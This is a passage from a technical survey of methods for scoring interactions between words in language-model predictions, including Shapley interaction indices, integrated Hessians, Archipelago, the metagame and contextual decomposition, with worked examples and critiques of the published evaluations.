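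The theorem holds if the masking method chooses replacements for hidden features without regard to the visible ones. If hidden words are instead replaced with likely substitutes given the rest of the text, even the purely additive "Hong Kong" model appears to have an interaction of about 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. The theorem also assumes that the analyst has chosen a high enough order. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments on tabular data, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) relied on interactions among many features at once. An order-two index for a model like that has to fold many higher-order interactions into its scores.

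Statisticians know the same decomposition as functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). It splits a function into a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair, and so on. The effect of a set S is the function's average over all features outside S, minus the effects of all smaller subsets of S. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if v(S) is this average at a particular input, the ANOVA effects there equal the Möbius coefficients. This connects attribution to a much older literature, which also uses these effects to divide up the variance of a model's output when the features are independent.

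Fumagalli and colleagues use the link to sort existing methods by two choices. The first is how to fill in hidden features: with a fixed reference input, values drawn regardless of the visible features, or values drawn to match them. The second is how much the joint effects of larger sets count towards a smaller set. A pure effect excludes them, a full effect includes them entirely, and a partial effect includes a share. For a pair in the idiom, the pure effect is 0 and the full effect is 1. The indices give partial effects, so their values lie between 0 and 1. Computing a pure or full effect for a pair requires four values of v(S), while computing an exact partial effect requires all 2ⁿ.

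They applied this to a sentiment model and the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 when all words were masked. "But" had a negative pure effect, yet its Shapley value and full effect were positive. The pure and full effects would be equal if "but" had no interactions, so the difference shows that it interacts with other words. At order two, the n-Shapley values were strongly positive for the pairs "bad, but" and "but, enjoyable", as a reader would expect, since "but" turns the sentence away from the bad acting.

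### Estimating the scores

For twenty words, an order-two index has 190 pair scores, and going to order three adds 1,140 triples. The number of scores is manageable, but each pair has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible contexts, and exact scores require running the model on all 2²⁰ masked versions of the text, about a million. At ten runs per second, that takes 29 hours for one prompt, and each additional word doubles the time.

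Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) built *shapiq*, a software library for these indices. For test problems with up to 16 features, they stored every value of v(S), which takes 65,536 model runs for a problem with 16 features. For larger problems, they used models whose exact scores can be calculated with a known formula. Anyone explaining an ordinary prompt has to estimate the scores from a sample of masks.

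The first estimators sampled random orders of the words, which wastes many runs. For the Shapley interaction index, for example, each order gives information only about pairs of words that are adjacent in it. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the formula so that every run helps estimate every score, including those of all 190 pairs in a 20-word text. For a given pair, a masked text counts positively if it shows both words or neither, and negatively if it shows exactly one. Its weight depends on the index and on how many words are visible.

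The estimates are unbiased, or right on average. The method works for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy property and whose weights are known. With K samples, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single sample's contribution. Halving ε without raising this bound therefore takes four times as many samples.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words each, short enough to calculate the exact scores for comparison. For the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling orders with the same number of model runs. For Faith-Shap, it was less accurate than regression, which fits the surrogate directly to a sample of masks, but it was more accurate than regression on synthetic functions of 30 variables.

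Regression had already done well in Tsai and colleagues' own test, which used a BERT sentiment classifier and 50 reviews of 15 words each. Faith-Shap needed about 890 runs to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, while Shapley-Taylor needed 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. The difference may come from the estimation method rather than the index, because only Faith-Shap was estimated by regression. Fumagalli and colleagues thought it unlikely that the other two could be written as a regression problem of the same kind. A year later, *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) estimated the Shapley interaction index with a sequence of regressions, one for each order. Fitting all orders in a single regression with the Kernel SHAP weights does not converge to that index, however many masks we sample.

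Tsai and colleagues also give examples of interactions they found with Faith-Shap, using 4,000 masks per review. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818. In a review that begins by calling a film poor, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair scored −0.375. These examples show that interaction scores can detect reversals that single-word scores hide. They do not show how often such strong interactions occur, because Tsai and colleagues selected them for being interesting.

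No estimator was best on all 100 test problems in *shapiq*, which cover far more than text. Regression methods worked best for explaining individual predictions, where most of the interactions involved few features. Muschalik and colleagues also used a Shapley-weighted R² to measure how well the indices predict v(S) at each order. Adding pairs to the single scores improved the fit considerably, but only the best-fitting indices are sure to improve with each added order. Problems dominated by large joint effects needed a higher order for a good fit.

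Triples are harder to estimate than pairs. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that with a SHAP-IQ-style estimator and masks drawn evenly across sizes, the variance of a Shapley interaction score grows with n for pairs and with n² for triples. With twenty words, triples may therefore need about twenty times as many runs as pairs for the same precision. An ordinary regression needs roughly as many runs as the surrogate has coefficients, and an order-three surrogate has 1,351 coefficients for twenty words and 166,751 for a hundred. Sparse methods for long inputs need fewer runs because they assume that most coefficients are zero.

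Thies and colleagues' own method, ProxySHAP, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled masks and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. This is fast because two words can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same path from its root to a leaf. The trees only approximate the model, so ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in whatever they missed and add them as a correction. The correction reliably improves single-word scores, but for larger sets of words its random error can outweigh the benefit. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. On 54 datasets, including some from language tasks, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and an earlier tree-based method. It can handle thousands of features.

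More runs do not help if the values of v(S) are noisy, as they are when each one averages over random substitutes. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with an artificial checkerboard function that has a single high-order interaction. With too few substitutes per value, they found spurious lower-order effects. More substitutes removed these effects when the true interaction involved three variables. When it involved seven, they could detect the interaction but not measure it precisely, even with a million substitutes per value.

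### A choice of convention?

Five reasonable indices can give different scores to the same pair of words and rank the pairs in a sentence differently, so a score may reflect the choice of index as much as the model. Axioms do not settle which index to use, because each index has its own. Fumagalli and colleagues call the right extension of the Shapley value an open research question. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, add that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice, even when the axioms supposedly define a unique method. One reason is that the axioms apply to the value function, which depends on how the researcher masks words. Gevaert and Saeys also prove that any method that scores features by removing them is equivalent to an index for some game, even if it was not derived from game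 theory, so a game-theoretic formula does not in itself show that a method is good.

Tsai and colleagues argue in defense of the indices that fit to the model is a better criterion than an extra axiom, because anyone can check it on masked texts. This criterion narrows the choice of index but doesn't settle it, since the best fit depends on how the masks are weighted. With equal weights for all masks, as in ContextCite, the best order-two surrogate for the idiom gives each word −¼ and predicts ⅛ when no word is visible. Its errors are ⅛ for every set, smaller than Faith-Shap's errors of 1/6, but it is no longer exact when no words or all words are visible, so it does not satisfy efficiency. Tsai and colleagues call this version Faith-Banzhaf, and its pair scores are the same as those of the Banzhaf interaction index.

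The other reply, based on Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem, is that the convention only determines how to handle joint effects above the chosen order. When there are no such effects, the efficient indices agree. This reply seems to me too optimistic for long texts, where nobody can rule such effects out, but it does mean that disagreement between the efficient indices is evidence of higher-order effects.

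Exact Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley scores can differ at order two only if the text contains a joint effect of at least three words. For the idiom, the scores are ⅓ and ½ per pair, respectively. If the scores are estimated, the difference must also be larger than the sampling error to indicate such an effect. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence that there is no such effect, because several effects of three or more words can cancel out.

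Muschalik and colleagues advise choosing the index to suit the application, with n-Shapley values as a reasonable default, and warn that the wrong index can lead to misinterpretation. An analyst needs an efficient index to divide up the output and a best-fitting one to predict the effect of random masks. A pair score is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the index, the order and the masking method. If two indices disagree about an important pair, the analyst can calculate the third-order effects of the few words involved. For the idiom, this takes eight runs, and at order three all the efficient indices assign 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

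## Second derivatives and interactions with a direction

Interaction indices compare a model's outputs with words visible and masked, but gradients can also be used to find interactions. If two words interact, changing one alters how sensitive the model is to the other. For example, making "good" a little stronger raises the log-odds of "positive" when "not" is masked but lowers them when "not" is visible.

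The sensitivity of a function f to an input is a first derivative, and the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how the sensitivity to x₁ changes as x₂ changes. For f = x₁ + x₂, the sensitivity to x₁ is always 1, so the mixed derivative is 0. For f = x₁x₂, the sensitivity to x₁ is x₂, so the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of inputs. Because a word's embedding contains many numbers, a score for two words adds up the results for every pair that takes one number from each word's embedding.

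For a smooth function of two inputs, integrating the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the reference input and the actual input gives exactly the second difference. But the derivative at a single point can be misleading. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network that computes an exclusive-or, with output that is flat near all four combinations of its two inputs. The Hessian is therefore zero at each combination, even though the two inputs cancel each other out.

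### Integrated gradients applied twice

Janizek and colleagues' method, integrated Hessians, starts from the score φᵢ(x) that integrated gradients gives to word i. This score is itself a function of the whole input, so integrated gradients can explain it too. The part of φᵢ that comes from word j is Γᵢⱼ = φⱼ(φᵢ(x)). For two different words, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Start from the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies (xᵢ − xᵢ′) by the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over points a fraction α of the way from x′ to x.
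2. Differentiate it with respect to xⱼ. A change in xⱼ moves each point on the path by only a fraction α of that change, so a factor α appears next to the second derivative.
3. Integrate the result along the path from x′ to x, multiplying by (xⱼ − xⱼ′). At a fraction β of the way, the distance xᵢ − xᵢ′ has shrunk to β(xᵢ − xᵢ′), which adds a factor β.

The result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

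When i and j are the same word, the formula has an extra first-derivative term, because the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) in step 1 also changes. The scores Γᵢⱼ for a fixed i sum to φᵢ, and the scores for all i and j sum to f(x) − f(x′). Since Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ, the total for a pair is 2Γᵢⱼ. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats integrated gradients as an operator in the same way and builds higher-order attributions from it.

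Janizek and colleagues replace the integrals with a sum over fewer than 300 points, and about 50 are often enough. Their method was slower than the alternatives for a network with few inputs but scaled better. For 500 inputs and 1,000 examples, they estimated that even a rough version of the Shapley interaction index, with 200 samples, would take 1,000 hours.

They also compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classed it as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and a simpler convolutional network classed it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions plausibly explain why the models classed the sentence differently, which single-word scores would not show, but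 this is only one chosen sentence.

In another example, several negative adjectives described the same film, and they all interacted positively with one another. The adjectives were redundant, so each one lowered the score less when the others were present. This counts as a positive interaction because the output measures positive sentiment.

### Networks with no curvature

Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that returns max(0, z). Its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The second derivatives of a network built from ReLUs are also zero wherever they exist. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) reproduces the AND spam filter when visible words are 1 and masked words are 0. The interaction between the two words is 1, but the Hessian is zero on both sides of the corner, so integrated Hessians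 cannot detect it.

Janizek and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/s) × ln(1 + e^(sz)), after training. SoftPlus rounds off ReLU's corner, and a larger s brings it closer to ReLU. The network needs no retraining, but its outputs change. In the AND filter, the second difference falls from 1 to 0.86 with s = 10 and to 0.24 with s = 1. The distortion is unusually large here because a single visible word puts the input exactly on the corner. A very large s avoids this distortion but confines the curvature to a narrow band that a coarse sum can miss. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed has an upper bound that grows with s².

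Other researchers smooth the network differently. *SmoothHess* (2023) averages the network's output over Gaussian noise and takes the Hessian of the result. *H-Sets* (2026), which studies image classifiers, uses another approximation to ReLU because it gave less noisy explanations than SoftPlus. Most language models don't need this smoothing, since BERT, GPT-2 and most of their successors already use smooth functions such as GELU, which have ordinary second derivatives.

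### Two contexts in place of a derivative

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, avoid derivatives altogether. Their method, Archipelago, replaces the mixed derivative with the second difference Δᵢⱼ(T), which compares finite changes and works for any model. As an index that averages over all sets T of other visible words is expensive, Archipelago uses only two: all the other words, and none of them. The strength of the interaction is

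½ × [ Δᵢⱼ(all other words)² + Δᵢⱼ(∅)² ].

For a text of thirty words, this takes 932 model runs, twice as many as checking every pair in the full text alone. The second context reveals redundancy that the first doesn't. In the OR filter with "free", "prize" and "winner", for example, each pair has a second difference of −1 when the third word is masked. Squaring removes the sign, so the strength doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

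Some interactions appear in neither context. Suppose the filter requires "claim" and at least one of "free", "prize" and "winner". In the full text, "free" and "prize" have no effect because "winner" already meets the second requirement, and on their own they have no effect because "claim" is missing. The second difference for "free" and "prize" is −1 only when "claim" is visible and "winner" is masked. Archipelago partly makes up for this by merging overlapping pairs into larger sets. Here it detects the interaction between "claim" and each of the other words, so it puts all four in the same set.

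Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions requiring a particular mixture of visible and masked words are unlikely. They checked this with BERT by tracking how the list of strongest pairs changed as they added contexts. The second context changed the list a great deal, and a third, chosen at random, changed it much less. This supports stopping at two contexts, but it also shows how much the apparent interactions depend on which other words are visible.

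On four artificial functions with 40 inputs, Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. The alternatives, including the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, did little better than chance on three of the four. Tsang and colleagues had designed those three functions around the two contexts, so this is unsurprising, but it illustrates a real weakness of averaging over contexts. If an effect requires twenty words to be present, then for any two of them, the other eighteen are all present in only one of 262,144 equally likely contexts, and a random sample will almost never include that one.

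Archipelago uses the second difference only to find interacting words. It then scores a set of words S by the total effect of including only those words, v(S) − v(∅). Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the log-odds of "positive" by 2, and together lower them by 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, but Archipelago gives the pair a score of −3, which is easier to read as an explanation of a negative prediction.

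For a BERT sentiment classifier, Tsang and colleagues compared the most extreme phrase scores from each method with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.13 for integrated Hessians. But the ratings measure a phrase's sentiment, while Shapley-Taylor and integrated Hessians measure how much the phrase's effect differs from the sum of its words' effects. Integrated gradients, which only adds up word scores, reached 0.74. The comparison is therefore good evidence for Archipelago's way of scoring phrases, but little evidence of which method measures interactions best.

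### Joint effects that leak into single words

Baniecki and colleagues use the function f = x₁ + x₁x₂² to compare methods that try to separate joint effects from individual ones. With a reference input of zero, x₁ alone contributes x₁, x₂ alone contributes nothing, and the two together contribute an additional x₁x₂². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 10, with 1 from x₁ alone and 9 from the pair.

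Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. In x₁x₂², a third goes to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, so the scores are 1 + 3 = 4 and 6. Integrated Hessians then divides each joint part a second time:

- The score of x₁ contains a joint part of 3, of which 1 goes back to x₁ and 2 to x₂.
- The score of x₂ is a joint part of 6, of which 2 goes to x₁ and 4 back to x₂.

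The individual scores are therefore 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, although the individual effects are 1 and 0. The pair gets only 4 of the joint effect of 9. In general, if mᵢ and mⱼ are the exponents of two inputs and M is the sum of all exponents in the product, the pair gets 2mᵢmⱼ/M² of the joint effect. This is half for x₁x₂ but just 2 percent for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which is also a pure interaction. In the AND filter with a very sharp SoftPlus, integrated Hessians gives about a third of the output to each word and a third to the pair, although neither word has any effect alone.

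Janizek and colleagues call what remains of a feature's score after subtracting its interactions its "main effect", but 4 is wrong as a measure of what x₂ does by itself. These numbers can still be defended as the part of each word's score that comes from its own value. Under integrated gradients, a word's score is zero if the word equals its reference input, so the word's own presence does help to explain its score.

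Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two remedies. The first calculates the individual and pair effects from the Möbius coefficients, subtracts them from the function, and applies integrated Hessians to the remainder. The second, called Sum of Powers, gives each word its Möbius coefficient and divides each larger joint effect among the pairs in proportion to the sum of their exponents. In the example, the scores are the correct ones: 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 9 for the pair. For a three-way product such as x₁x₂x₃², Sum of Powers gives 3/8 to each pair that includes x₃ and 1/4 to the other pair, while Shapley-Taylor would give each pair 1/3.

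They regard this sensitivity to exponents as an advantage over Shapley values, which divide even x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ equally between the two inputs. The advantage is less clear for words, because x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂ when each input can only be 0 or 1. The exponents describe what the model does between the masked prompt and the real one, where the embeddings usually do not correspond to any text.

### The metagame

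The effect of "not" on the score of "good" could in principle differ from the effect of "good" on the score of "not". Most interaction measures give a single number for both. Baniecki and colleagues measure the two effects separately with a method they call the metagame, which treats the score of one word as a game among all the others.

Choose a target word i and any attribution method. Keep i visible, reveal a set S of other words, and calculate i's score in the resulting text, φᵢ(S ∪ {i}). This score plays the role that the model's output plays in an ordinary Shapley calculation. The effect of word j on the score of i is the Shapley value of j in this game:

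φ(j→i) = Σ [ φᵢ(S ∪ {i, j}) − φᵢ(S ∪ {i}) ] / [ (n − 1) × C(n − 2, |S|) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain neither i nor j. The individual effect φ(i→i) is i's score when every other word is masked, φᵢ({i}).

In "not good", the Shapley value of "good" is 2 when it is the only visible word and 0.5 when "not" is also visible. The individual effect of "good" is therefore 2, and the effect of "not" on the value of "good" is −1.5. The Shapley value of "not" is −0.5 alone and −2.0 with "good", so its individual effect is −0.5, and the effect of "good" on the value of "not" is also −1.5.

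For a given target, the effects always sum to the original score. By efficiency, the Shapley values of the other words add up to the difference between the game with all of them visible and the game with none:

Σ φ(j→i) = φᵢ(N) − φᵢ({i}), for all j other than i.

Adding the individual effect φᵢ({i}) gives φᵢ(N), the score of i in the full text. The proof requires only that the attribution method can score masked texts. So a reader can start with one score per word and break down only the surprising scores, instead of reading a table of every pair of words.

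In 2001, Hausken and Mohr decomposed Shapley values into effects of one player on another. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this decomposition amounts to applying the Shapley value twice. It leaks in the same way as integrated Hessians. The metagame avoids the leak because it keeps the target word visible throughout.

### Where the direction comes from

The table shows the results for x₁ + x₁x₂² at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3.

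| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Effect of x₂ on the score of x₁ | Effect of x₁ on the score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Metagame with integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Metagame with gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

With Shapley values, the two directions are equal, as they were for "not good". This is always so. The metagame takes the share m(S)/|S| that a word's Shapley value receives from each set S and divides it equally among the other |S| − 1 words, so the effect of j on i is

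φ(j→i) = Σ m(S) / [ |S| × (|S| − 1) ],

summed over all sets that contain both words. Swapping i and j changes nothing. The sum is also exactly half of the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair at order two. In the three-word idiom, where m(S) = 1 for the full set, each word has an effect of 1/6 on each other word, and the two directions add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of ⅓. Baniecki and colleagues prove a similar link between the metagame with integrated gradients and Sum of Powers, whose pair score is the sum of the two directions.

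The direction therefore comes from the attribution method. The second difference of two words is symmetric, so a model's outputs on masked texts alone cannot show which word influences the other more. Gradients and attention can give unequal effects because they use further information about the model. Whether that information is meaningful depends on the method. With gradient times input, the effects of the two inputs on each other add up to 27, although the joint term is 9. The metagame decomposes that method's scores accurately but does not fix errors in them.

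Baniecki and colleagues also trained a tiny 760-parameter transformer to add and subtract whole numbers from −9 to 9. When the number after a minus sign is unknown, the sign should have no effect on the expected answer, because positive and negative numbers are equally likely. Integrated Hessians gave the sign an effect of its own, while the metagame correctly assigned the sign's influence to its interaction with the number. This task is a useful check because the correct attribution is known, which is rarely true for ordinary text.

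### Pulmonary embolism and other pairs

Baniecki and colleagues applied the metagame to language models using AttnLRP, an attribution method that passes the score of an output token backwards through the network with special rules for attention. They tested eight versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, they averaged the scores over up to 100 generated tokens and estimated the Shapley values from a sample of masked prompts. The sample size was 32 times the number of other tokens in the prompt, or 1,248 for a prompt of 40 tokens.

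One prompt was to classify a radiology report: "Chest CT shows no evidence of pulmonary embolism; lungs otherwise clear." AttnLRP gave high scores to "radiology", "embolism" and "CT". The metagame showed that the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Because these effects have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could report a weak interaction or none. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that "pulmonary" adds little information until the reader knows what is in the lungs, while "embolism" is informative on its own and shares some of its influence with "pulmonary" when both are present. The direction also depends on AttnLRP, so another attribution method might not reproduce it.

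The metagame also gave large interactions to "chest" and "CT" in this prompt, as one would hope, and to "class" and "ify", which interact because the tokenizer splits "classify" in two. In other prompts, repeated words, such as two occurrences of "patient" or "market", sometimes had negative interactions, which suggests redundancy.

For a more systematic test, Baniecki and colleagues wrote 21 prompts and labelled two to four interacting pairs in each, including negations and phrases such as "false positive". They ranked all token pairs by interaction strength and calculated recall, the share of labelled pairs in the top few percent of the ranking, with cutoffs up to 15 percent. Recall did not differ significantly between model sizes, but it did between instruction-tuned models and those with only pretraining. The researchers attribute this difference to the pretrained-only models not understanding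 some of the prompts.

The comparison with plain AttnLRP is not entirely even. To rank pairs without the metagame, Baniecki and colleagues added the two tokens' scores and took the absolute value, so two tokens with scores of +3 and −3 get 0, however important each one is. They chose this method because single scores fail to explain such pairs, but adding the absolute values would have given a baseline that was harder to beat.

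The test also uses the larger of the metagame's two directional scores for each pair. If that maximum is ranked against individual directional scores, as the description of the test suggests, the metagame has an advantage by chance alone. With unrelated random scores, the larger of the two would fall in the top 15 percent of individual scores 28 percent of the time.

A more basic limitation of human labels is that a pair of words that looks important to a person may not matter to the model. Baniecki and colleagues describe the study as a "qualitative showcase of a few prompts" and say that a rigorous comparison would also have to measure faithfulness. I take the Gemma results as examples of what the method can find, not as evidence that it finds the right interactions.

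### Earlier measures of direction

In 2022, Masoomi and colleagues proposed a directional measure called the bivariate Shapley value. As Baniecki and colleagues explain it, the calculation sets the model's output to zero whenever the target word i is masked, then finds the Shapley value of each word j under this modified output. For "not good", the effect of "not" on "good" is −1.75, and the effect of "good" on "not" is −0.5.

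These numbers differ, but they do not measure interaction alone, because the bivariate score includes part of j's individual effect. In the adding spam filter, with "free" as the target, adding "prize" changes the modified output by ½ if "free" is visible and by 0 otherwise, so its score is ¼ even though the true interaction is 0. The scores for each target also sum to the model's whole output instead of the target's own score.

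Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, criticise Masoomi and colleagues' measure as noisy and propose another. Theirs compares the marginal contribution of i with and without j, averaged over orders in which j comes before i. For any set T of other visible words, the comparison is

[ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] − [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ].

This is the second difference Δᵢⱼ(T), which is symmetric, and the weights depend only on how many words T contains. An exact calculation must therefore give the same result in both directions, despite the word "asymmetric" in the title. For x₁ + x₁x₂², Baniecki and colleagues get half of the joint term, or 4.5, in each direction.

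Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences between the two directions. For the review "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT classed as negative, the effect of "might" on "not" was stronger than the effect of "not" on "might". They attribute this to the meanings of the two words, but sampling error is a more likely explanation, since they estimated each score from 500 random samples.

Lu and colleagues' measure did well at finding influential words. They used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to turn the pair scores into a ranking of single words, then deleted the top 20 percent. On film reviews, this lowered BERT's probability for its original prediction by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.11 for Archipelago and 0.09 for the Shapley interaction index. For RoBERTa the reduction was 0.43, but it was only 0.17 when they calculated the scores by filling the gaps with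 padding tokens instead of random words. The masking method thus accounts for much of the improvement. Because the test deletes single words, it does not show whether the pair scores or their directions are right.

### Curvature without pairs

In 2026, second derivatives also appeared in an attribution method for models that generate text. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score each prompt token by its influence on the next token the model produces. The score combines three quantities:

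- a weight based on how much attention carries information from the prompt token to the output;
- the size of the second derivatives with respect to the prompt token's embedding;
- the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the prompt token is masked.

HETA adds its second and third terms with equal weight and multiplies the sum by the first. It uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token's embedding to itself, so its second derivatives do not capture interactions between tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues write that they capture interaction effects. For example, each input's own second derivative is 0 for f = x₁x₂, which is purely an interaction, and 2 for f = x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction. HETA can still show that a token in an interaction matters, but mainly through masking, as leave-one-out would.

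The other argument for using second derivatives is that they reveal influence where the gradient vanishes, but they can vanish there too. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of ln(1 + eᶻ) for very negative z, where the function is almost flat but a large change in z still has an effect. At z = −10, the gradient and the second derivative are both about 0.000045. Integrating along a path, as Janizek and colleagues do, handles flat regions better than adding a second derivative at the same point.

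HETA nevertheless outperformed nine other attribution methods on four models. On a test with distracting sentences between related words, its faithfulness score for Llama-3.1-70B was 9.9, compared with 1.55 for the next best method. That score measures how the model's output shifts when researchers perturb the input according to the token scores. Removing any of HETA's three components made the results worse, so the curvature does seem to help, even if not for the reason given. HETA also uses more memory and takes longer to run, especially on long texts. Pramanik and colleagues calculated second derivatives in only the last six layers of the 70-billion-parameter model.

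HETA could probably be extended to pairs of tokens. It multiplies the Hessian by random vectors that are non-zero only for one token, without ever building the full matrix. In the exact version of the calculation, each product contains entries for every token in the prompt, but HETA keeps only the entries for that one token. The discarded entries describe how that token changes the model's sensitivity to the others.

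## Scoring phrases and sets of words as units

Scoring a whole phrase as one unit gives a single score that includes every interaction among its words. For learning that "used to be my favorite" is negative, this is simpler than reading a table of interactions for the ten pairs its five words form. Comparing the phrase's score with the scores of smaller parts can show where the interactions arise.

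### Revealing a phrase or removing it

A researcher can score a phrase S by revealing it alone, v(S) − v(∅), or by removing it from the full text, v(N) − v(N without S). For "not good", which is the whole text in the earlier example, both scores are −1.5. But the two approaches score the individual words differently, so subtracting the words' scores from the phrase's score gives different results:

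- Revealed alone, "not" scores −0.5 and "good" scores 2. The difference is −1.5 − 1.5 = −3, which is the interaction.
- Removed from the text, "not" scores −3.5 and "good" scores −1.0. The difference is −1.5 + 4.5 = +3.

With removal scores, the subtraction always reverses the sign of the interaction between two words, so the redundant nouns in the prompt about the doctor and his patient would look like a synergy. Several of the methods below compare a phrase with its parts, so their results depend on how they score the parts.

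### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase without masking anything. The method runs the full text through the network and tracks how much of each intermediate result comes from the phrase. They designed it for LSTMs, networks that were common in language processing before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and stores what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word, it multiplies parts of its memory by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much to keep.

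The method splits the hidden state into β, the part due only to the phrase, and γ, the part that involves at least one other word. It updates the split at every step:

- When the network takes a weighted sum, the method applies the weights to β and γ separately.
- When the network multiplies two numbers, the method expands the product (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂). The phrase keeps β₁β₂, and the other three terms go to γ. If the numbers are 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, their product is 25, of which the phrase keeps 2.
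- When the network applies a curve such as tanh, the phrase gets its Shapley value in a game between β and γ, which is ½[tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)].

After the last word, the network's output weights turn β into a score for the phrase. To measure the effect of a negation, Murdoch and colleagues took the score of the whole expression and subtracted the scores of the negating word and the phrase it negates. The results clearly separated positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", from negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out scores, the two groups overlapped.

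Another test used film reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. It measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 percent of the positive phrases.

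This is good evidence that contextual decomposition recovers a phrase's own sentiment, but it doesn't show that the other methods are wrong about the model. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is positive by itself but may well make the model's prediction more negative after "used to be". The decomposition is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that errors can arise in dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words.

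### Building a tree from single words

A thirty-word text contains 435 phrases of two or more consecutive words, too many to show a reader. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of networks and used the resulting scores to choose which phrases to display. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring words and repeatedly tries adding one adjacent word to a group. It prioritizes additions that raise the group's score most, and continues until it covers the whole text. In "not very good", for example, "very" and "good" combine into a strongly positive phrase, which "not" then turns negative.

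Singh and colleagues call the rise in score an interaction, but the rise also includes the added word's individual effect. In a purely additive model, adding "wonderful" to "a" would raise the score a great deal with no interaction. The tree therefore shows how the score changes as phrases grow, but a phrase's place in it does not prove that its words interact.

The tree can still help to locate an error. In one review, an LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. It went wrong only when it combined the two phrases, scoring the result as positive.

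To test whether such explanations help people, Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to identify the more accurate of two models. They had randomly rearranged a quarter of one model's weights, which reduced its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8 to 79.8 percent. The students did better than chance on the reviews only when they saw the trees or the plain contextual decomposition scores. The difference between these two was not significant, so the study doesn't show that the tree itself helped with text.

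### Averaging over other contexts

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, pointed out that a phrase's score under contextual decomposition still depends on the rest of the sentence. Under the tanh rule, for example, a phrase with β = 1 scores 0.76 when γ = 0, 0.48 when γ = 1 and 0.38 when γ = 3. They argue that to measure what two phrases gain by combining, we first need a score for each that doesn't depend on the other.

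Their simplest solution, sampling and occlusion, has three steps:

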